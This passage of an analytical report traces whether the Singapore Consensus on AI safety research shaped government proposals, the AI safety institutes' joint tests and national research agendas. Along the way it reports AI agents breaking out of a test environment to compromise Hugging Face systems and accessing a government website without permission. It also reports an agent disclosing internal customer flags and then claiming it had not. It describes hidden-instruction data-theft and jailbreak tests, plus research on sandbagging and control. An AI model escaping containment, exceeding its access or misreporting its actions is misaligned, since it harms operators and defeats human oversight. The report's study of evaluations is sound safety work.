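The Consensus also came up at a panel of digital ministers and officials on 20 February 2026, when the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, introduced Singapore as a leader in AI governance and gave the Consensus as an example (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). She mentioned it in passing while introducing a question about turning science into practical tools. Tiedrich was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, so she probably already knew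 of the Consensus. Her remark is therefore poor evidence that it had reached people outside the circle that produced it.

### Singapore's proposals to the United Nations

In September and October 2026, Singapore's leaders made several proposals for governing AI internationally, some of which resemble parts of the Consensus. The proposals concern what governments should do, so even if the Consensus inspired them, it would have affected policy rather than research. Bengio and colleagues call the 2026 edition "not a policy document", but they hope it will inform international coordination and standards as well as research funding.

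The most ambitious idea came from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, like the UN's convention on climate change (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Balakrishnan presented it as one option among others, and also suggested an international body to set technical standards for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model.

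Little connects this proposal to the Consensus. Garekar's report of Balakrishnan's speech does not mention the Consensus, which excludes policy research and so does not recommend a treaty. Balakrishnan warned about loss of control, the use of AI to make weapons, and political and economic disruption. The Consensus covers these dangers, but so does the International AI Safety Report, and by September 2026 they were familiar topics in discussions of AI risk. Other leaders made similar proposals. Turkey's president called for a common legal framework for AI at the same assembly, and more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding international oversight of the most advanced models.

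On 12 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong also proposed a global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements, according to *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026). The Consensus recommends research on how outsiders can audit models securely, which such a watchdog would need. But people have called for independent audits of AI for years, so this is weak evidence of a connection.

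### The incident-reporting pilot

A stronger candidate is Wong's proposal of 28 October for countries to share reports of serious AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes the plan, which he presented at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely. The incidents would include near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although the businesses and governments that use the models also see failures.

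The Consensus recommends something very similar. In 2025 Song and colleagues named recording serious incidents as an area of mutual interest. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues included "shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents" among their priorities on cyber misuse, and listed shared incident reporting as one of five directions that matter for every policy concern they discuss. Wong and the Consensus also both use aviation as an analogy. Wong compared his pilot to international aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses, and the Consensus uses the example of Boeing and Airbus.

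On 24 September, a month before Wong's speech, Tan Kiat How made related arguments at a forum that aims to strengthen ties between Singapore and China. Tan is a minister of state in the digital ministry, which oversees IMDA. According to Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, he argued that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on how to evaluate it, when a dangerous capability should trigger extra safeguards, and how to report incidents. The 2025 edition had identified all of these, at least in part, as areas where rivals had reason to cooperate. Tan's ministry had sponsored the Consensus, so he or his speechwriters could easily have drawn on it.

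There are other plausible sources, though. Ministers had already discussed incident reporting at the May 2025 roundtable. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that in February 2026 the head of the OECD, Mathias Cormann, listed incident reporting among the most critical pieces of safety infrastructure to develop and pointed to an international reporting framework already taking shape. Aviation is also a standard comparison for anyone who wants an industry to learn from its mistakes. Wong himself urged countries to build on existing efforts instead of duplicating them.

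Recent events gave Singapore a more immediate reason to act. Lee places Tan's speech in the context of public alarm about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. One OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another had accessed an Australian government website without permission. Anyone who followed the news that summer might have wanted a way to share information about such failures.

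Neither Lee nor AsiaOne mentions the Consensus. News reports leave out much of what a speaker says, so this omission is weaker evidence than one in an official text such as the strategy update. Most likely, the Consensus was one of several documents that kept incident reporting on officials' minds, and the incidents of 2026 made reporting urgent. Singapore would probably have proposed something similar without the Consensus. A stronger case for influence would need a document showing that the pilot's designers used the Consensus, for instance to choose incident categories.

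The pilot could still affect research later. Someone would have to work out how to classify incidents so that countries' reports are comparable, and researchers with access to the reports could study failures that users now keep to themselves. But this depends on countries joining what is so far only a proposal. Participation would be voluntary, and Finland and Norway promised further expert talks without setting a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

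## Joint projects of the AI safety institutes

Some governments had agreed on shared priorities for AI safety before the Singapore Consensus. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member, so the Network can't show whether rivals will work together, but its members can assign their own staff to whatever they agree on.

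In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems
- testing, including common best practices and possibly joint exercises
- guidance, such as shared approaches to interpreting test results
- inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development

These are kinds of activity rather than research topics, and almost any project an institute proposed would fit under one of them. The members also qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The mission statement alone would therefore have had little effect on what anyone researched.

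### The pledge for research on AI-generated content

The Network was much more specific about synthetic content, meaning the text, images, audio and video that AI systems generate. At the launch it outlined a joint research agenda on the subject. It asked for work on how secure current methods of labelling and tracing such content are, on new methods, and on safeguards to stop models from producing harmful material. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million "in response to this agenda":

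| Funder | Pledge | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its foreign aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one fiscal year | Responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship aligned with the agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting, preventing and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
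| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropies | $1 million | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI models |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 in 2025 | Support for the agenda |

The headline figure evidently includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money, which gives a total of $11.27 million. Including all four years of the Korean money would bring the total to $16.67 million.

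Although the pledges were explicitly linked to the research agenda, the agenda may not have prompted them. The Network announced both together, so the funders must have made their decisions before the public could read the agenda. They may have helped choose the topic, or officials may have compiled spending that was already planned. NIST says CSIRO "is investing" the Australian money, which could refer to an existing programme. The American money was also for training people and deploying AI overseas, and NIST does not say how much was for research on synthetic content.

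The American pledge was about a third of the first-year total, and most of it probably never reached researchers. Two months after the launch, Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and his administration began to dismantle USAID. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reports that the government cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes, including several that involved AI, such as a project with Mozilla to teach responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries. USAID officially closed on 1 July 2025, according to Eco-Business' *After a year of big cuts, where does US aid stand*. Bloomberg Law does not mention the $3.8 million, and USAID could have spent some of it before the cuts, because the fiscal year had begun in October 2024.

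The AI Safety Fund followed up its pledge with a call for proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists synthetic content as one of four subjects on which the fund had invited applications, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The fund gave 11 grantees more than $5 million in total. Some of the grants were for other subjects, such as detecting biological threats, so the total doesn't show whether synthetic content received the promised $1 million. There seems to be no public account of whether Korea, Australia, the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network spent what they had pledged.

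None of the Network's joint tests was about synthetic content, either. The institutes had already started on something else.

### The pilot and the language tests

In October and November 2024, before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, as a trial run. They gave it three standard sets of questions. Two of these were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Singapore's institute, describes what they learned.

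On school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The experts, who met weekly, compared their code and records and found that the gap came from how their software read the model's answers and from limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, and the American institute, which had put the most work into its instructions to the model, got the highest score. Differences of this size could lead two governments to disagree about a model only because they had tested it differently.

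The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

They acted on this in the next exercise, published in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore and Japan led the work on safeguards and announced it as their Joint Testing Report on 11 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean,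 Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

For this they produced more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language checked its judgments. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. The gap was at most about 10–15%. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In several languages the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway, and such mixed answers still need a human judge. These results are only indicative, because the tests used two models, one run per language and few human reviewers.

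The same exercise included more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, some from a French benchmark. Japan and Korea translated cyber tests into their own languages. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts in advance, which Singapore AISI says made the results quicker to review. Within three months, the pilot had therefore changed how the institutes worked.

### The agent tests

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the findings were published alongside a Network meeting in Vancouver. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, did not take part in the exercise. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led tests of hacking ability.

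In Singapore's part, two models had to carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as email and file readers. Some tasks were openly malicious, like finding a fake passport. In others, an ordinary request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or money. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, an agent might have to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password.

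UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of the two models behaved acceptably in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. Pass rates reached only 60–70% even on the risks the models handled best, compared with about 99% in the language tests. Agents may well be less safe than chatbots, but the tests used different models and tasks, and an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task outright. Overall, safeguards were only marginally stronger in English than in other languages.

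Because of lessons from the language tests, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) used two models as judges instead of one and asked human reviewers to record more than a pass or fail, such as whether an agent invented facts or said one thing and did another. The second judge helped show how unreliable such judges were. One disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, usually because the judges were too lenient.

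In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more models and varied the settings. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their ability. UK AISI presents both findings as emerging best practices for running such tests.

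### Singapore and Korea's test of data leaks

The agent tests led directly to a smaller joint test by Singapore and Korea. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the reason as what staff noticed during the earlier tests, when agents mishandled sensitive data even though nobody was trying to trick them. Staff also noticed that fake details, such as the address bob@example.com, led agents to assume they were in a simulation, and the paper gives this as a reason to make the tasks more realistic.

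The two institutes published early results in January 2026, refined the test and then ran it again with a different mix of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version, which had 12 everyday tasks, such as processing a refund, booking a flight and welcoming new employees. Each institute ran every task ten times with each of three models. Agents completed between 15% and 58% of runs with no errors and no mishandled data, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks.

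Agents could complete a task well and still do it unsafely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded details of the supplier. In all of Singapore's runs of this task, two models met every standard for helping the customer but also broke at least one data-handling rule. In another case, an agent told a customer about internal flags that marked the customer as a risk, then reported that it had not revealed them.

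In the January results, the automated judge had disagreed with people on 18% of safety criteria at both institutes. In the final version, this fell to 0.5% in Singapore and 4.7% in Korea. The institutes had improved the criteria, but they had also changed the models and tasks, so the better criteria may not explain the whole drop. Scores still depended on who ran the test. On the tasks Singapore had designed, the same model had a perfect run 58% of the time in Singapore and 35% of the time in Korea, because each institute had built its own software. The same difficulty had come up in the pilot, but this time the institutes deliberately kept the differences to see how much they mattered.

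Singapore combined the subjects of the earlier joint tests, languages and data leaks, in a 2026 challenge for a wider group. The challenge was in red teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave. Participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries looked for data leaks in AI applications, working in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*.

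### A new name and a short list of questions

In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), after a meeting in San Diego the week before. The UK became the Network's coordinator; the United States had been its first chair. The Network's purpose also narrowed. In 2024 members had wanted to advance AI safety and reduce harm through research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The new focus was "the science of AI measurement and evaluations", which the UK government linked to public trust and the adoption of AI.

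This probably changed less for the staff than the name suggests, because every joint test until then had been an evaluation exercise. If anything, the members rewrote their priorities to fit the work they were already doing.

The larger change was from running tests to writing guidance. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no joint exercise by the Network published after the agent tests of July 2025. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which members agreed, such as stating an evaluation's purpose before starting it. It also listed five open questions. By July, when members met in Seoul, they had completed their first best-practice document, and three institutes had each published an answer to one of the questions:

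- Singapore wrote about how to test whole AI systems rather than just models.
- Canada wrote about what information evaluators should share.
- France wrote about what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that these papers built on the February list. This is the best evidence in the Network's record that a shared list led to new work, but it is modest. The papers discuss methods rather than report new experiments, and each institute may have put forward a question it already wanted to answer. Unlike the Singapore Consensus, the list had five items, each small enough for one institute to tackle in a few months, and the people who wrote it were in a position to do the work.

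### What explains the projects

The Singapore Consensus can't have caused the pilot or the language tests, because both were finished before its first meeting in April 2025. The three institutes had also run the pilot before they signed the Network's mission statement, so the statement can't have caused the pilot either.

The agent tests and the Singapore–Korea project came out after the Consensus and fit it. Song and colleagues had asked for better ways to measure AI risks and named agreed methods of evaluation as something rivals could share. But the institutes give other reasons for what they chose to test. Seah and colleagues say they picked fraud and data leaks after considering earlier studies of agents and common real-world risks. Baek and colleagues cite the agent tests as the origin of their project and do not cite the Consensus. Singapore's institute co-wrote Baek and colleagues'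 report, and Lee Wan Sie, who later joined the steering committee of the Consensus, had contributed to the agent tests. The staff almost certainly knew of the Consensus, but they don't seem to have needed it to decide what to do next.

The institutes' permanent staff are a better explanation. Vij and colleagues name 46 contributors to the language tests, and 33 of them are also listed for the agent tests. Seven of the eight people who wrote the Singapore–Korea report had worked on the agent tests too. These people already had the contacts and software, and the problems left over from each project gave them a reason to start the next.

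To work together, the institutes needed not only staff but also a task that none of them could do as well alone. Before the Network's launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised it to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' skills and gained from collaboration. Testing in ten languages fits this advice well, since few institutes could find native speakers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili among their own employees. The Network gave the institutes a way to find each other, and without it they would probably have tested fewer languages and compared methods less. These benefits came from a standing organisation with regular meetings, which a published list can't replace.

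The Network's record on inclusion also shows that a stated priority can do little without resources. Adan and colleagues examined what every member did in the three multilateral exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, which brought local concerns into the agent tests. But it isn't recorded as running a model in any exercise, and others designed the scoring. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Canada isn't recorded as running models either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain who ran them. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead.

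## Whether national institutes changed their agendas

National AI safety institutes were well placed to act quickly on the Singapore Consensus, and several had staff among its contributors. Song and colleagues list three people from the British institute, two each from the Japanese and Korean institutes, and none from the American one. They list nobody under the Canadian institute's name, but they include contributors from Mila and the Vector Institute, two of the three AI centres that work with Canada's research programme.

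The institutes made many of their most important choices before the Consensus came out on 8 May 2025, so it can't explain them.

| Date | Choice | Could the Consensus have affected it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Canada names a roadmap for its research programme | No |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute and adds a team on crime | No |
| 27 February 2025 | Canada's first call for proposals closes | No |
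| March 2025 | The British institute expands its work on preventing harm | No |
| 6 May 2025 | The British institute publishes its research agenda | Only through the draft or the April meeting |
| 3 June 2025 | The United States replaces its safety institute | In principle |
| 4 June 2025 | Canada announces its first ten grants | Only in the choice among proposals already submitted |
| November 2025 | Canada launches research networks | Yes, at least in the choice of winners |

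### Britain: a new name and a change of emphasis

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad mission. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes a plan to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand the risks of advanced AI and govern it. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology minister, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

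People disagreed about how much this changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

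The crime team changed what the institute studied, and so did the exclusion of bias, if the institute would otherwise have studied it. But the agenda it published in May 2025 was broader than its new name suggests. It included emotional attachment to chatbots, overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, which are not usually considered security topics.

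A larger change of emphasis came in March 2025. For its first year or so the institute had mainly measured what AI systems could do and how dangerous that was. In the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it announced that it would now do and fund more research on reducing the dangers. It was hiring for three kinds of work:

- **Safeguards** are measures that stop people from misusing a model.
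- **Control** aims to keep a system from causing harm even if it is trying to get around its restrictions.
- **Alignment** aims to make systems act as people intend, so that they don't try to cause harm in the first place.

The institute's stated reason was that the gap between what AI could do and what safeguards could prevent was growing fast. All three subjects appear in the Consensus, which came out two months later. Someone who compared the institute's work in 2024 and late 2025 might therefore credit the Consensus with a change the institute had already announced.

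### Britain's research agenda and what followed

The institute published its full agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). That was ten days after the meeting in Singapore and two days before the Consensus came out. British staff could have taken ideas from the meeting or the draft, but ten days left little time to reorganise a research programme, and the main subjects had been settled by March.

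The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dangerous uses of science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. It also covers methods for measuring AI systems and research on safeguards, control and alignment. The institute describes only societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. It says it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. These criteria are closer to a ranking than anything in the 2025 Consensus, although the institute does not rank its six areas.

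The agenda is detailed enough to compare with the institute's later work. In it, the institute promised more information about a set of 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. It also planned research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and on AI's powers of persuasion. In December 2025 the institute's director reported progress on all three (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). The persuasion research, which had more than 76,000 participants, had been published in *Science*. Under a new partnership, the institute and Google DeepMind were to study whether reading a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, how AI affects people emotionally, and how it affects the economy. The May agenda had included all of these subjects in some form.

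Beaumont lists ten achievements. In the one on international collaboration, he credits the institutes' international network and does not mention the Consensus. A director's review leaves out a great deal, so the match between the May agenda and the later work is stronger evidence than this omission. The institute seems to have spent the rest of 2025 carrying out its own plan.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute was still describing its research under headings from the 2025 agenda, including cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. In May 2026 a reporter found four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which is the kind of safeguard testing the institute had described a year earlier.

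Some things did change. The AI Security Institute's list of vacancies in October 2026 shows one team for cyber and autonomous systems, which had been separate areas in the agenda. The institute also invited interest in "Next-generation Agentic Controls and Forensics", which may correspond to the Consensus's call for logs of AI agents' actions. But by that autumn agents had broken into real computer systems, so the institute had an obvious reason to study the subject even without the Consensus.

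### The United States: a new name and new tasks

On 3 June 2025, less than four weeks after the Consensus came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and stay within NIST, the standards agency. The Consensus came out early enough to have influenced this change, but the reasons Lutnick gave had nothing to do with research priorities. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

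Some of the tasks the statement gives the center continue the old institute's work, including voluntary testing agreements with AI companies. Its tests for national security threats are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Other tasks concern competition with other countries. The center is to assess rivals' AI systems, look for hidden behaviour and foreign influence in them, track how widely other countries' systems are used, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

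Commentators again disagreed about whether the new name mattered. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

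The task list partly supports both. Testing for cyber and biological dangers remained on the list, so anyone working on those would have noticed less change than the announcement implied. But loss of control and alignment, which take up much of the Consensus, do not appear on it. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks also makes it harder to justify work on dangers that nobody has yet observed.

The new tasks also fit badly with the Consensus, which was meant to identify research that rivals can share. An American official acting on it would have looked for joint projects, but the United States did not take part in the joint test that the institutes published that July. If the Consensus had any effect on the American agenda, the change of government outweighed it.

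### Canada: a different document as the roadmap

Canada offers the clearest case of an institute using an international document to choose its research, but that document was the International AI Safety Report, not the Consensus. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) describes the institute's launch in November 2024. Out of C$50 million for AI safety, C$27 million went to a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at universities. The programme was to use the Report, then available only as an interim version, as its "initial roadmap for setting priority areas". The National Research Council would run separate projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity.

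This is a stronger decision-linked citation than any yet found for the Consensus. The programme's leaders repeated it when they opened their first call. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Nicolas Papernot, one of the programme's two directors, said it would try to answer some of the questions the Report raised. The topics included how to identify AI-generated content, what happens when developers train models on machine-made data, and how to protect privacy in health care.

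Even so, the Report may not have changed much. At the launch, CIFAR had said that the programme would build on work Canadian experts had already started, in areas such as AI-generated disinformation, health care and privacy. The topics announced two months later were very close to these. The Report covered a broad range of topics, and the directors mostly chose those Canada was already good at. They left out some of the others, planning to concentrate on current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a much more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival (Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

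The Report was also available when the programme needed priorities, whereas the Consensus was not. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Report, was the scientific director of Mila and had a long association with CIFAR. An international document probably has a better chance of influencing a new programme than an established one, particularly if the people running the programme know the document's author.

### The first Canadian grants

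Applicants could not have used the Consensus to choose their topics, because proposals were due by 27 February 2025, ten weeks before it came out. On 4 June CIFAR announced ten winners, each with C$100,000 for a year (Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The original plan was to fund up to six. The selectors could in theory have read the Consensus shortly before the announcement.

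Many of the projects match it anyway:

- Gillian Hadfield is using debate between AI systems to study how to align them with human values.
- Gauthier Gidel is looking for faster, automated ways to find weaknesses in language models.
- Mijung Park is developing ways to remove the influence of problematic training data from image generators and similar models.
- Sheila McIlraith is turning documents such as training manuals into formal rules for AI agents.
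- Bengio is working on more trustworthy explanations from language models, partly to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents.

The Consensus covers all of these subjects, at least broadly. If the call had opened three months later, the same ten grants would have looked like strong evidence of the Consensus's influence. Bengio's project also shows that one researcher's ideas can appear in both a research agenda and a funded project, since the Consensus includes his "Scientist AI" proposal.

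The other grants are further from the usual concerns of AI safety researchers. They include a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics, defences against false information in the databases behind search tools, safety equipment for automated chemistry laboratories and better ways for programmers to supervise AI-written code. The tenth project tests systems used in robotics, software and self-driving cars.

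*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects by the end of 2025. The ten grants account for C$1 million. The remaining C$1.4 million would exactly cover two research networks at C$700,000 each, the most that CIFAR had offered for these longer projects. In November, CIFAR launched networks on fake evidence in the legal system and on inequality between languages. The Consensus could have influenced the choice of winners, but CIFAR had planned to open the call in February, and AI-generated content had been a priority since the start. Inequality between languages had also come up in the institutes' joint tests.

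In early 2025 the directors had set existential risk aside, but by January 2026 Davidson was describing the programme's aims as including protection against "the loss of human control and oversight" as AI systems become more autonomous. The Consensus covers loss of control at length and might have had some influence on this apparent shift. But the change may only be in how the programme is described. Davidson presents loss of control as a kind of malfunction, as does the International AI Safety Report, and CIFAR had said in 2024 that the programme would address both short-term and long-term risks.

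The C$2.4 million is about 9% of the programme's budget, so most of the funding decisions were still to come. In March 2026 CIFAR awarded over C$1 million more for "sociotechnical challenges", problems that involve both technology and society. That label continues the programme's earlier direction and doesn't suggest a shift towards the more technical parts of the Consensus.

### Japan and Korea

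The joint tests allow a partial comparison for Japan and Korea. Japan's work on safeguards in different languages came before the Consensus, and Korea's later project on data leaks grew out of earlier tests. Both topics would fit under the Consensus, but neither institute had to change direction to work on them. The tests are only part of each institute's work, so the rest could have changed more.

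### Which way the ideas moved

The dates suggest that more ideas went from the British institute to the Consensus than the other way. The Consensus used the institute's March 2025 grant priorities as a source. It also cites a paper on tampering with models co-written by Stephen Casper, who helped coordinate the writing of the Consensus. That paper appears to describe the same research that the institute presents as its own in its agenda.

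The same pattern holds for the 2026 edition, which gave three subjects more prominence. Each was already in British plans more than a year earlier. Tackling child sexual abuse imagery was one of the criminal misuse team's first tasks in February 2025. The misuse of open-weight models was among the problems the institute named in March. Resilience was one of four priorities in its grant guide that month, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, and became a research area of its own in May. The international list therefore can't be the reason Britain took up these subjects, though this doesn't show that Britain put them on the list, because other governments and researchers were worried about them too.

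The Consensus could have influenced an institute without changing its agenda. Suppose ministers had wanted the renamed British institute to drop alignment, which sounds less like security than cybercrime does. Staff could have cited the Consensus as evidence that experts from many countries, including China, thought the work necessary. If that had saved the alignment team, the published agenda would show no change. Nothing public suggests that this happened, but a search for new topics would miss this kind of influence.

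### Elections, incidents and new models

Politics had a much more visible effect on the institutes than any shared list did. The American institute's tasks changed within five months of a new president taking office. In Britain, Kyle renamed the institute days after the Paris summit, and Fortune (2025) noted that his language closely resembled recent warnings against being too risk-averse about AI. Politics disrupted Canada's programme less. A bill to regulate AI died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, but the research money was unaffected and the call went ahead.

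New models and attacks also affect the institutes' work, because testing new models is a large part of it. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Tests that were difficult for one generation of models soon become useless for the next, so the institutes need better ones whether or not a committee has called for them.

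The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the British AI Security Institute found "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to the law firm Wiggin. In April 2026 two ministers used that finding in an open letter warning businesses that AI could now do hacking work that had once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). That summer the institute published research showing that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The 2026 Consensus gives priority to the same subjects, but the institute had tested Mythos months before that edition came out.

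An institute's work also depends on access to models, and the British institute cannot legally compel companies to share them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. During that time, one government's request could stop the institute from testing new models before release, which is central to its work, even though scientists agreed that such tests were valuable.

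Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore think the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build up Britain's AI testing industry, though this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. They also suggest that it develop a research agenda on verification or on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The 2026 Consensus asks for research on both topics. But they cite calls from people in the industry to support the case for verification, so even if the institute followed their advice, the Consensus would be only one possible source of the idea.

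## Two grant programmes with agendas of their own

The national institutes made most of their choices too early for the Singapore Consensus to have affected them, but two large grant programmes came later. The British institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, twelve weeks after the Consensus came out. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme in early 2026. Staff from both organisations contributed to the 2025 edition, and both organisations published a research agenda for applicants to follow. These two funders were likely to be among the first to build calls for proposals around the Consensus, if any did.

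Grants to researchers new to AI safety would be the best sign that either programme changed what people work on, because a grant to someone who already studies a topic may only make an existing project larger.

### Who paid for the Alignment Project

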